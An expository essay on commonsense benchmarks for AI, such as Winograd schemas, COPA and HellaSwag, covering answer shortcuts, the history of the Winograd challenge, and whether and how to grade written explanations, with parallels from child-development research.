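# Requiring Explanations in Commonsense Benchmarks for AI, and How to Grade Them

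## What commonsense benchmarks ask and what an explanation would add

A commonsense benchmark is a set of questions that tests whether an AI system has the everyday knowledge people use without noticing, such as that a dropped cup falls, that insults make people angry, and that nobody eats while asleep. Most of these benchmarks offer a few possible answers to each question, and a program checks the system's choices against a key. This answer-only scoring is cheap and gives the same result no matter who runs it, but it doesn't show how the system arrived at its choices. Some researchers therefore ask for an explanation with each answer, because they think a system is less likely to produce a good reason by chance than a right answer.

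No one has defined common sense precisely. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, describe it as broad background knowledge about objects, events, social relations, beliefs, goals, emotions and norms, rather than a single skill. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, define it more narrowly. They separate common sense (mountains are high) from "referenced" knowledge, which people look up or learn from books (Washington is the capital of the United States). In a hand-labelled sample from the popular benchmark CommonsenseQA, they found that about 27% of the questions, plus or minus nine percentage points, depended on referenced knowledge. This matters for benchmarks that require explanations, because a bare fact like Washington being the capital leaves little to explain.

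### Three question formats

In a Winograd schema, the system has to choose what a pronoun refers to. The format is named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," where "it" could refer to the trophy or the suitcase. Readers pick the trophy at once, and most of them probably never notice the ambiguity.

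Every Winograd schema is a pair of sentences. Changing only "big" to "small" makes the suitcase the right answer. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) calls "big" the special word and "small" the alternate, and proposes that a test include one randomly chosen sentence from each pair.

The pairing prevents a program from beating chance with a rule that ignores the special word. For example, a program that always picks the noun named first gets the "big" half right and the "small" half wrong. Because the half is chosen at random, its probability of a right answer is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Any other rule that ignores the special word, such as picking the nearest noun or the subject of the sentence, also averages 50%, because it gives both halves the same answer, which is right for only one of them.

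To do better than chance, a system has to respond to the special word, and the designers hoped that this would require everyday knowledge. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz spell out the knowledge needed to interpret "he" in a story in which a bank customer stabs a teller. If "he" then goes to the emergency room, "he" is the teller, because stabbing wounds people and badly wounded people need urgent treatment. If "he" goes to the police station, "he" is the customer, because stabbing is a crime and the police take suspects in for questioning.

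In COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a system reads about an event and chooses the likelier of two causes or two results. Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, gives the example of a man who broke his toe. The system must decide whether the likelier cause is that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. There are 1,000 such questions, with the right option in random position, so guessing scores 50%. The wrong option is less plausible but not necessarily impossible. For example, Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, concede that a man who loses his balance on a ladder could conceivably climb up it, which is one of their wrong options. People still agree almost perfectly on the answers. Two raters differed on 26 of the 1,000 questions, and the designers replaced those. Unlike an explanation of a plain fact, a full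 explanation of a COPA answer should also give some reason for preferring one option over the other.

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is a benchmark of 12,247 questions with five options each. The questions are based on ConceptNet, a large database of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Paid online workers saw a concept such as "river" and three things found at rivers, then wrote questions that only one of the three would answer. Two more wrong options were added to make each question harder. One question is about where on a river a person could stand to see water falling without getting wet. The options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a stream and the bottom, and the answer is the bridge. When the benchmark came out in 2018, people scored 89% and the best model scored 56%, while guessing would score 20%. Other researchers have since collected written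 explanations for its answers.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2011 to replace the Turing Test, which a machine passes if a human judge takes it for a person. The only contest took place in 2016, with six entries and a best score of 58%. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports that this score came after a correction to faulty input files, and that no entry got above 48% on the day. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), reports that by November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 schema sentences. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the contest used 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from ordinary prose and never reached its planned round of schema sentences. Both scores count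 only correct answers. Commonsense Reasoning, the body that promoted the contest, announced that it would grade only the final list of answers, after the organisers decided against requiring explanations.

### Right answers without the knowledge

A shortcut is a pattern that yields right answers on a test without the knowledge the test is meant to measure. COPA contains one. Without the sentence about the broken toe, the choice between the sock and the hammer has no right answer, so any system that sees only the options should score 50%. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) describes this experiment with RoBERTa, a language model of the time, which averaged 59.6% when trained on the options alone. The likely reason is that certain words were associated with correct or incorrect options. In the training questions where "was" appeared in only one of the two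 options, that option was correct 62% of the time. For "the", the figure was 39%. A system that favours options with "was" and avoids those with "the" will therefore score above 50% without using the first sentence at all.

A shortcut in the test does not prove that a given system uses it. The same experiments compared scores on questions that the options-only model could solve with scores on those it could not. When given the full questions, BERT, an older model, scored 84% on the first group and 72% on the second, while RoBERTa scored 92% and 85%, a gap about half as wide. The word pattern therefore inflated BERT's score considerably and RoBERTa's less, but neither model relied on it entirely.

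Winograd schemas have shortcuts too. Pairing the sentences cancels out every clue except those that involve the special word. In one pair, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one half and removed in the other. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so word association is enough to resolve the "repaired" half. Trichelair and colleagues, cited by Kocijan and colleagues, counted 37 such sentences among the standard 273.

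If right answers came mostly from knowledge that a system can reuse, systems with high benchmark scores should also do well on related tasks. Gevers and Daelemans tested this with 23 models, four well-known commonsense benchmarks and eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge about people's beliefs, speakers' intentions or physical events. The benchmark scores helped predict performance on some of the tasks, most clearly one about false beliefs and one about whether a story is physically possible, but helped little or not at all on others. This may be because the models used shortcuts on the benchmarks, or because the tasks need different knowledge. Correlations of this kind don't show which explanation is right.

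### Four explanations for one right answer

Suppose four systems all answer "the trophy" to the "big" half of the trophy item, and each adds a free-text explanation (a justification in its own words).

| Kind | Explanation for "the trophy" | Its bearing on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | "A thing has to be smaller than the space it goes into. If the trophy is too big it won't go in, and a bigger suitcase would only help." | Connects a fact about fitting to the answer |
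| Circular | "The trophy is what is too big, because its size is too large." | Repeats the answer in other words |
| Irrelevant | "People win trophies in competitions and like to keep them on a shelf." | True, but unconnected with fitting |
| Contradicting | "The suitcase has to hold the trophy, so the suitcase is what is too big." | Supports the other option |

Under answer-only scoring, all four systems get full marks. Real models produce faults of these kinds. *Digital Socrates* (Gu, Tafjord and Clark, 2023) sorts the flaws in model explanations into eight types, including a lack of any justification, irrelevance, and a conclusion that doesn't match the answer. In its study of four 2023 models on science and commonsense questions, about 13% of the explanations given with right answers had a significant flaw. GPT-4 identified the flaws, and the count covers only critiques that human annotators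 judged good. Current models may well have a different rate, but answer-only scoring cannot detect these flaws, however common they are.

A marker can accept a bad explanation (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail). Circular explanations are the most likely to cause false passes, because they are grammatical, stay on the subject and agree with the answer key, and a marker in a hurry may not notice that they contain no reason. A false fail can happen when a good explanation takes an unexpected form. For example, "If the suitcase were too big, the trophy would go in easily" doesn't mention the trophy's size, but it rules out the other option, which is enough in a two-way choice. A marker who expects a sentence about objects and the space inside containers might still reject it.

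A different problem arises if the sound explanation came from the program that always picks the noun named first, with a separate component writing the text. The explanation is true and convincing, but it has nothing to do with how the program chose. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. For this program, the faithful explanation would be "I picked the first noun", which does not explain why a trophy does not fit in a suitcase.

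Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since a person who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers have to measure faithfulness through indirect signs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of such methods as an open problem, because their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. A marker who gives the sound explanation full marks has therefore learned that it explains the sentence well, but still doesn't know where the answer came from.

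### What an explanation could be evidence of

A good explanation might be evidence that the system has the relevant knowledge, that it used it on this item, or that it can communicate it to a reader. People who ask for explanations often want evidence of all three, but a single paragraph is stronger evidence for some than for others.

The sound explanation shows that the system has the relevant knowledge. It contains the fact about sizes and spaces, so the system must hold that fact in some form. An explanation can even reveal knowledge behind a wrong answer. Levesque and colleagues mention a far-fetched reading on which a small trophy does not "fit" a big suitcase, just as a small foot does not fit a big shoe. A system that chose the suitcase and gave this reason would be marked wrong, though it plainly has some grasp of fitting.

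It is harder to tell from an explanation how widely a model can apply what it knows. When a person defines a haiku correctly, a teacher can safely assume that the person will recognise one, because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found that this inference fails for language models. The seven models it tested defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they failed about 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write lines that rhymed. The concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and the models are no longer current, so these rates do not carry over to the item about the trophy and the suitcase, though the gap between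 stating a rule and applying it might. An explanation of that item covers only the trophy, although the same facts about size also apply to a picture on a printed page and to milk in a bottle, as Kocijan and colleagues point out.

Faithfulness concerns whether the system used its knowledge on this item. A system could have learned the relevant facts about containers and still have picked the trophy because it came first in the sentence. This matters if the test is meant to predict the system's answers to new questions, because a system that relied on word order will be wrong when the correct answer comes second. Someone who only wants to find out whether the system has the knowledge can perhaps ignore the distinction.

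Communicating commonsense knowledge is a separate ability from having or using it. The knowledge behind the trophy item is fairly complex when written out in logic, particularly the meaning of "too", yet Kocijan and colleagues think that readers of a well-made schema apply such knowledge automatically. People also get little practice in stating it. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat, quoted by Do and colleagues, remarked that saying such things to another person would probably be confusing or insulting. A child who fetches a larger bag for the trophy has used the knowledge, but may offer no better explanation than "because it's big". If the gap that Mancoridis and colleagues measured is any guide, language models may well have the opposite imbalance and explain things better than they can apply them. A marker whose sense of a good explanation comes from listening to people could easily be too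 hard on the child and too generous to the model.

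## Deciding whether to require an explanation

The designers of the Winograd schema challenge had to decide whether a system should explain its pronoun choices, and they wrote down their reasons. In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested requiring an explanation. According to Kocijan and colleagues, they wanted to guard against systems that could solve the schemas but couldn't do commonsense reasoning.

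Others had already predicted such systems. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, one of the designers, that he expected the challenge to attract clever engineers who would find brute-force tricks for one narrow kind of sentence and ignore the larger problem of understanding language. Two months later Ed Hovy, who works on language processing, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the challenge. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a pass would, by itself, convince them that a system was intelligent.

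Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote most of the schemas, opposed requiring explanations. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2015), he considered three versions of the idea: judges could inspect a trace (a record of the program's reasoning steps), the system could explain itself in words, or it could answer follow-up questions. He raised five objections, not all of which apply equally to the three versions.

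### Davis's five objections

Davis's first objection was that requiring explanations would make marking less simple. A Winograd question has two options and an undisputed key, so markers don't have to award partial credit or use their judgement. A contest with a prize would lose this advantage, because the organisers need a single verdict and the explanations would have to count towards it. The designers of a research benchmark can keep it by publishing the answer score as before and listing the explanation marks separately, so that readers who distrust those marks can ignore them.

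Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, later admitted that while anyone could count the right answers, it was hard to tell whether the schemas were good, for instance whether word association alone could solve one. People still had to make subjective judgements, but they made them when writing the questions.

His second objection was that people, whose scores serve as the standard for machines, may not explain their answers well. Davis quoted Sherlock Holmes on how much easier it is to know something than to explain why one knows it. In his example, a sack of potatoes is above a bag of flour, so "it" has to be moved first. Davis imagined asking someone how they know that "it" isn't the flour. The person answers that the potatoes were on top, so of course they had to go first, and that it wouldn't make sense the other way. He doubted that many people would do better, expected the question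 to annoy them, and thought an explanation of this quality was probably easier to fake than the right answer.

The imagined reply is better than it looks. It identifies the relevant fact, that the potatoes were on top, and omits only that the upper sack is in the way of the lower one, which most listeners would fill in without noticing. But a marker who accepts the reply from a person has to accept it from a machine too, and a machine can produce it from a template. For the trophy item, the template gives "The trophy was too big, so of course it didn't fit. It wouldn't make sense the other way." With the wrong answer filled in, the same template gives a false sentence, but the marker would already have found that mistake by checking the answer key, so the explanation adds almost nothing to the answer.

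A stricter marker would reject the reply, but then many people would fail a test that is supposed to be easy for them. This seems the most serious of the five objections. A designer can partly avoid it by collecting explanations from a few people who are good at giving them, but can then no longer say that any ordinary reader would pass. Follow-up questions don't obviously help either. Davis couldn't think of a good one for the potatoes example. The natural question, what would have to be moved first if the potatoes were underneath, is just the other half of the schema.

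Third, Davis objected to the extra work for the designers, who would have to write guidelines and sample explanations. This work would probably have been modest. Davis took about 20 minutes to write each schema, and a sample explanation would have added a few more. Marking takes more work because somebody has to repeat it for every new system. The 2016 contest had six entries and 60 questions, which would have meant 360 explanations. Two markers who each spent a minute on every explanation would have needed 12 hours between them. At the same rate, marking a single system on the 10,042 public validation questions of HellaSwag, a popular commonsense benchmark, would take about 335 hours. The objection is therefore weak for a contest but strong for a large benchmark that developers run on every new model.

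Davis's fourth objection appeals to Alan Turing's idea that we should judge intelligence by the tasks a program can do, whatever its method. Davis directs this mainly at traces, and it has little force against explanations in words, since explaining something is also a task. Even for traces, the objection faces the difficulty that the pronoun test itself relied on an assumption about method. Its designers took success as a sign of common sense because they assumed that nobody could resolve the pronouns any other way. Kocijan and colleagues list this assumption as a mistake, since people may use everyday knowledge to do a task that a computer does differently.

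Finally, Davis foresaw a long argument if a system passed on its answers but failed on its explanations. He was probably right, but leaving explanations out didn't prevent an argument. When systems began to score around 90%, researchers disagreed about what the scores meant. Elazar and colleagues, whom Kocijan and colleagues quote, attributed much of the apparent progress to lax evaluation, leftover clues in the questions and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. Explanations would at least have given both sides some more evidence.

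### The odds, and how the challenge ended

Davis also made an argument about probabilities. The drawbacks of requiring explanations were certain, he wrote, while the flaw they were meant to fix was only possible. This is a reasonable way to set up the decision, but the size of each harm matters as well as its probability. Let *p* be the probability that some system passes without the ability the test is for, *c* the probability that marking its explanations would expose it, *L* the harm done by an undeserved pass, and *K* the cost of collecting and marking the explanations. Requiring them is worthwhile if

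*p* × *c* × *L* > *K*.

Davis thought *p* was very small. He could imagine a trick that worked only on halves of Winograd schemas, but he found it implausible. He also thought it extremely unlikely that purely statistical methods would succeed at hard pronouns in general, and said that if they did, he would be ready to believe that they were enough for intelligence. He thought *L* was low too, because the contest rules required a winner to publish an account of how the program worked, so a shallow trick would have earned its inventor little credit. That safeguard suits a program made of hand-written rules, but the builders of a language model can describe how they trained it and still not know which patterns it relied on for a particular sentence.

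Less than five years later, a system passed 90%. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, had built the first system to do much better than chance, roughly as Hovy had predicted. In their retrospective, Davis, Kocijan and others wrote that Hofstadter, Boutilier, Hovy and Ortiz had been right, and that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but was not an adequate test of common sense. They did not conclude that statistical methods were enough for intelligence.

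Kocijan and colleagues say that the designers left explanations out because they had no clear way to evaluate them, and that the omission "may have hastened the defeat" of the challenge. They add that if explanations had been required, they would probably now be writing about how hard the marking was and what the results meant. In terms of the inequality, *p* was much higher than Davis had thought, but nobody had a good estimate of *c*. There is some evidence that *c* was above zero for the models of the time. Researchers later built sets of reasons for Winograd schemas, such as WinoWhy, and found that models that chose the right answer often could not give the right reason, or even pick it out.

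They conclude more generally that tests that are easy to evaluate are often not definitive. They compare the challenge to a multiple-choice exam, on which a student can learn to do well without knowing the subject. Most test designers had nevertheless chosen tests that are easy to mark. The retrospective found that only one of the 48 tasks labelled as common sense in BIG-bench, a large shared collection of tests, allowed free-form answers, and it found no free-form question answering in 56 other text benchmarks. But a test that is laborious to mark can also prove little, as it would if it accepted explanations like the one about the potatoes.

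The retrospective questioned in 2022 whether language models had common sense, and models have become far more capable since then. But its criticism of the evidence applies however capable the models are. One would expect a score of 90% on the schemas from a system with common sense, but also from one that had learned a great deal about which words go together.

### Right answers without the question

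HellaSwag shows how little a right answer can prove. Each item gives the beginning of a passage, taken from a video description or a how-to article, and asks which of four continuations fits. An early language model wrote the wrong continuations. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on the benchmark with and without the beginnings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. If the models had picked at random without the beginnings, the figure would have been about 25%.

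All ten models in the main comparison chose correctly on the same 18% of items without seeing the question. Ten independent random guessers would all be right on about one item in a million. The most likely reason is that many of the wrong continuations are obviously bad even without the question. Chizhov and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the items, and it found utterly implausible wrong options in 85% of them. One such option is to improve the colour of a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats."

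A model can use the question and still make the same choice it would make without it, so the 68% figure doesn't mean that the models ignored the question 68% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored about 84% with the question and 62% without it, and 71% of its choices stayed the same. A perfect reader that also scored 62% without the question would keep 62% of its choices, because it would choose correctly every time once it saw the question. The figure also depends on the test procedure. OLMo 2, another model of that size, kept 74% of its choices when the researchers compared how probable it found each continuation, but only 50% when it saw all four and had to name one.

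The experiment mainly shows a weakness in the items. On a large share of them, a right answer is no evidence that the model understood the situation, because the model would have given the same answer without knowing what the situation was.

In the same check on other benchmarks, Gemma 3, a smaller model, scored 86% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, and 77% without the questions. On Winogrande, a large set of sentences modelled on Winograd schemas, its score fell from 59% to 50%, which is chance. Winogrande's options are single words that don't indicate the answer by themselves. But deleting the sentence can't reveal clues inside it, such as the association between roofs and repairs, so Winogrande could pass this check and still contain shortcuts.

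It isn't clear that explanations would have exposed the faulty items in HellaSwag. A model that rejected the car-seat option as gibberish might give that as its explanation, which would show the marker that the item was faulty. But it might reject the option for that reason and still write a sensible paragraph about upholstery. Running the program once more with the questions deleted checks every item in the benchmark.

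### The same dispute about children

Developmental psychologists have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether a child's answer is enough to show understanding. Many of the arguments concern conservation, the understanding that rearranging things doesn't change how much there is. *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983) describes one of Jean Piaget's tasks, in which a child sees two even rows of chips and watches the experimenter spread one out. Preschoolers typically say that the longer row now has more. An older child says that the rows are still equal, and psychologists disagree about whether the child must also say why.

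The psychologist Charles Brainerd argued in 1973 that a child's judgment alone should count, because a child may grasp an idea before being able to put it into words. Brainerd and Hooper (1975), in *A methodological analysis of developmental studies of identity conservation and equivalence conservation*, applied this criticism to conflicting findings. Researchers disagreed about whether children first learn that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes, or that it still equals another quantity it matched before. Brainerd and Hooper attributed the conflict to two probable errors, requiring explanations and testing children who were too old. If children learn both ideas before they can explain either, requiring explanations could make the ideas seem to arrive together, whichever came first.

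Suppose that 60 out of 100 children understand conservation and the other 40 guess between two answers. If only the answer is graded, about 80 children will pass, which is 20 too many. If a reason is also required, and only half of the children who understand can give an acceptable one, 30 will pass, which is 30 too few. The first error can be corrected, because guessers are wrong about half the time. The 20 wrong answers therefore imply about 40 guessers, and subtracting them from 100 leaves 60. No such correction works if the 40 children have a shortcut that always gives the right answer, because all 100 then pass and the scores don't reveal the shortcut.

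The second error is harder to fix, because nobody knows in advance how many children understand without being able to explain. *Of Blickets, Butterflies, and Baby Dinosaurs*, a study of how children work out causes from evidence, reports that only 38% of the children in one condition and 30% in the other gave a relevant justification when asked. Older children gave one more often, but there was no significant difference between children who had answered correctly and those who had not.

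The wording of the request also affects the explanation. In *compensation arguments on conservation tasks* (1973), the experimenter asked some first and second graders "How do you know?" after a task with water, and challenged others by pointing out that the water level seemed to contradict their answer. The challenge drew out more compensation arguments, which say that one change makes up for another, such as that the water is higher because the glass is narrower. If a marker required that kind of reason, a child's score would depend partly on which question the experimenter asked.

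A child who understands can also give the wrong judgment. In a version of the task presented by the science-video publisher JoVE, 12% of children answered correctly when the experimenter rearranged the objects on purpose, compared with 62% when a naughty bear seemed to do it by accident. One possible reason is that children interpret the question differently after an adult has deliberately changed something.

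A newer dispute about whether young children understand false beliefs also involves shortcuts. In the classic task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. By the end of the preschool years, most children can say that Maxi will look in the first cupboard. Psychologists usually conclude that these children understand that Maxi has a false belief. But *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes another way to reach the same answer. The child reasons that Maxi didn't see the move, so he doesn't know where the chocolate is, so he will look in the wrong place. With only two cupboards, the wrong place is the first one, so the child can answer correctly without thinking about what Maxi believes.

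Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) argue in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* that most children do reason this way until middle childhood. Their evidence comes from studies of 580 children aged four to seven. When asked to justify correct answers, the children didn't mention false beliefs. These explanations are weaker evidence than they seem that the correct answers hid a failure to reason about beliefs, because an adult might also say "he didn't see her move it" and leave the listener to infer the belief, just as Davis's imagined reader left out why it matters which sack is on top.

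Their theory also predicts that children will fail some tasks in which the character's belief is true, and a review of earlier experiments found that they do. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, a reply to Fabricius, defends the usual view and attributes these failures to how the tasks come across to children in conversation. It proposes testing the two views with a story about two characters, one with a true belief and one with a false one. The usual view predicts that children who understand belief will get both right, and the rival view predicts that they won't, so the test doesn't require grading explanations.

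Some researchers avoid choosing between the two rules. In *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, children had to recognise that they couldn't know which toy bricks had a certain property, because the bricks were stuck together and nobody could test them separately. The researchers scored the children's claims, then their reasons, and called a response "robust" only if both were correct. Readers can therefore see how much the stricter rule changes the results.

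Brainerd's concern for children who can't put their knowledge into words hardly applies to a fluent language model. But the difference between guessing and using a shortcut matters a great deal. A model that has found a reliable clue in the answer options will be right far more often than chance, so correcting its score for guessing won't help.

### When an explanation is worth its cost

Explanations are most clearly worth grading when users will need them. A tutoring program that correctly answers that the trophy is too big, but can't tell a pupil why that stops it from fitting in the suitcase, fails at part of its job. In this case the benchmark is testing the explanation as well as the answer, so it matters less whether the explanation also shows how the program chose its answer.

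Explanations can also be worth requiring when a lot depends on one result and the test is small. Twelve hours of marking is little work if the result could lead to a public announcement that a machine has acquired common sense. The organisers should decide beforehand what they will conclude if the answers are good but the explanations are bad, since Davis was right that people will otherwise argue about it afterwards.

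A designer who is still trying out a test can learn from explanations without grading them. Reading fifty or so may turn up a question with two defensible answers, or a wrong option that no sensible person would consider. This use of explanations probably takes the least work, and it doesn't require graders to agree.

Requiring explanations is too expensive for a developer who compares hundreds of versions of a model during training. The developer needs a quick, repeatable score and can tolerate some shortcuts as long as better versions still tend to score higher. Even Chizhov and colleagues acknowledge that HellaSwag may be useful for this. Explanations also aren't worth the expense for questions about bare facts, because there is so little to explain.

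If a designer suspects that models are using a particular shortcut, changing the test is usually easier than requiring explanations. The designer can delete the question and see whether the score falls, or follow Davis's proposal to mix in difficult sentences from ordinary text. Changing the test is also the better choice for someone who wants to know how a model reached its answers, because a convincing explanation may have had nothing to do with the choice. For example, a buyer who suspects that a model always picks the first noun can put the suitcase before the trophy and ask again.

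## Choosing the form of the explanation

A designer who requires explanations can let the system choose a reason from a list, make it fill in a fixed form, or let it write freely. For the trophy item, the system might tick "A thing has to be smaller than the space it goes into", enter "is larger than" between "trophy" and "suitcase", or write its own sentence. A program can mark lists and some forms, but these also give the system hints about what a good explanation contains. Most of the results below come from before 2025 and concern models that are now obsolete, such as BERT. They are weak evidence about current models, but they show ways of scoring points without a good reason that newer models could also use.

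### Selecting a reason

When a system chooses its reason from a list, a program can grade the choice against an answer key, so most of the work goes into finding good wrong reasons. These must be plausible enough that a system can't rule them out without using the question, but not so sensible that some turn out to be right.

*WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020) collected reasons for the answers to the 273 standard Winograd schema sentences. Five people explained the correct answer to each sentence. *WinoWhy* added the five reasons given for the twin sentence, where the other noun is correct, and five written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Five annotators judged each of the resulting 4,095 candidates. A reason counted as good if at least four annotators found it plausible, and as bad if no more than one did. The dataset kept only these, 1,270 good reasons and 1,595 bad ones.

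In one item, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education and "he" is very grateful. All five annotators accepted as a reason that people feel grateful for help from others. Only one accepted "he's the one who's given him the money to do so," which describes Bob and so supports the wrong answer. Another candidate reason, that Charlie is the one who got help, split the annotators three to two and was dropped from the test, although it seems a good start to an explanation.

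Reasons from the twin sentence are tempting because people wrote them and they mention the right objects, but some of them are correct. "Only small objects can fit into large objects" explains both halves of the trophy pair, since a trophy that is too big and a suitcase that is too small break the same rule. Counting every reason from the twin as bad without a vote would have penalised systems for accepting the most general explanation.

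A system taking the test sees the sentence, the correct answer and one reason, and has to classify the reason as good or bad. Classifying every reason as bad would score 55.7% (1,595 out of 2,865). The best model that had not trained on these reasons, a version of RoBERTa, scored 58.2%, although it had answered 87.6% of the schema sentences correctly. Part of this gap may come from the procedure, which counted a reason as good if the probability the model assigned to the sentence and reason together was above a cutoff. That probability also depends on how long the text is and how common its words are, so a model could rank the reasons for each sentence well and still score badly when the same cutoff is used for every sentence.

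Training on some of the reasons raised the best score to 77.8%. The trained models may have learned to recognise good reasons, but most of the reasons GPT-2 wrote were bad, so the models may instead have learned to recognise its style. One of its reasons for Charlie's gratitude was "of the circumstances of his birth", followed by some stray initials. WinoWhy scores for models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find and may not exist.

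He, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *WINOLOGIC*, thought that WinoWhy's annotators had accepted too many flawed reasons, and turned to formal logic. One of their items is about a father who couldn't lift his son because "he" was too weak. Experts first translated the story into formulas, which state that someone was weak, that this person was either the father or the son, and that the father could not lift the son. They then added a piece of common sense:

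Poss(lift(*x*, *y*), *s*) ≡ Strong(*x*, *s*)

In words, *x* can lift *y* in situation *s* exactly when *x* is strong in that situation. The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, to confirm that these formulas give the father as the answer. Finally, they translated the rule into English and changed a few words to make a false version. In the true version, a person who is "not strong enough" can't lift another person, and the false version replaces that phrase with "way too strong".

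This produced 562 sentences, half of them true. The theorem prover checks that the answer follows from the rule, but not that the rule is true. Taken literally, the rule above implies that a strong person can lift anyone, however heavy. Six students therefore also checked the English sentences. The researchers tested models on the 518 sentences where at least five students agreed with the label.

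No model scored above 58%, and most were within a few points of 50%, which is chance. The cutoff can't explain all of the poor results, because one of the three testing procedures didn't use one. It swapped the father and the son and checked which version the model assigned the higher probability. Models that had first trained on WinoWhy did no better. On one version of the test, they classified 72% of the true sentences correctly but only 29% of the false ones, because they labeled most sentences true whether or not they were. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another labeled most sentences false, and classified 16% of the true ones and 86% of the false ones correctly. An overall score near 50% doesn't reveal either tendency, so a test of this kind should report accuracy on true and false sentences separately.

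The true and false sentences in WinoLogic differ by only two or three words, so a system can't use writing style to tell them apart. But the false sentence about lifting is false whatever the story is. A system that knows strength helps with lifting can reject it without working out who was weak, so the item tests knowledge of a general fact more than it tests an explanation.

One remedy is to use wrong reasons that are true but irrelevant. *Does It Make Sense?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2019), a pilot study that grew into a public competition the next year, made this a guideline. In one example, a system has to choose why it makes no sense to say that John put an elephant into the fridge. The right reason is that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge. One wrong option, "An elephant cannot eat a fridge", is true and mentions both things but doesn't explain the problem. The other, that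 elephants and fridges are both usually white, breaks the guideline. Elephants are grey, so a system could reject this option just because it is false.

In the pilot, BERT chose the right reason 45.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing and about 98% for people. In the competition that followed, teams had 10,000 training items and the best system reached 95.0% (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020, *SemEval-2020 Task 4*). Some of this gain was probably real progress, but the items also contained clues. In the training set, words such as "not", "no" and "cannot" were about three times as common in right reasons as in wrong ones. In the development and test items, they were about 40% more common in right reasons, which were also about 10% longer. This clue may be hard to remove completely, because someone who explains why a thing is impossible will naturally mention what can't happen.

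### Requiring the answer and the reason together

WinoWhy and WinoLogic supply the correct answer, and the SemEval organisers scored the choice of a reason separately from the choice of the nonsensical statement. In Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a test introduced in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), a system is given a film still and a question with four possible answers, then four possible reasons for the right answer. It gets credit only if it chooses both the right answer and the right reason. Guessing would therefore score ¼ × ¼ = 1/16 on average, or 6.25%, compared with 25% if only the answer counted.

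In one item, the question is what will happen next. The researchers' own model, R2C, correctly chose that one person will say how cute another's children are, which would earn full marks if only answers were scored. But it then chose a reason that mentions a crib, and there is no crib in the picture. The right reason was that the first person is being polite about a photo of the children.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images, compares VCR to a two-step exam. Science teachers have used such exams, called two-tier tests, since the 1980s. A pupil chooses an answer and then a reason for it, and the wrong reasons are misconceptions that pupils are known to have. The teacher can therefore see from a wrong choice what to correct. A wrong choice in VCR is less informative because its wrong reasons are the right reasons for other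 pictures.

Reusing reasons in this way has an advantage of its own. Every right answer or reason also appears three times as a wrong option elsewhere, so it is right in exactly a quarter of its appearances, and a system gains nothing by learning which options tend to be right. When BERT saw only the options, it scored 27.7% on answers and 26.2% on reasons, barely above chance. A program decides where to reuse each option by giving every possible pairing a weight:

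*W* = log *P*(relevant) + λ log(1 − *P*(similar))

*P*(relevant) is the estimated probability that the borrowed option suits the new question, and *P*(similar) is the probability that it means the same as that question's correct option. An option therefore gets a high weight if it is tempting but unlikely to be correct by accident. The number λ sets the balance between the two probabilities, and the researchers chose it so that people would still score above 90%.

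This removes clues within the options, but a system can still match the options against other text in the item. BERT chose the right reason 64.5% of the time without seeing the picture, while R2C scored only 67.3% with it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, kept the picture but removed the question, and R2C's score on reasons fell only from 67.2% to 66.3%. They found that the right reason often repeats words from the right answer, which the system is given. When they replaced some of the words with synonyms, the score fell to 54.7%. Some of that drop may have come from poor English in the rewritten text, such as "He's around to begin singing."

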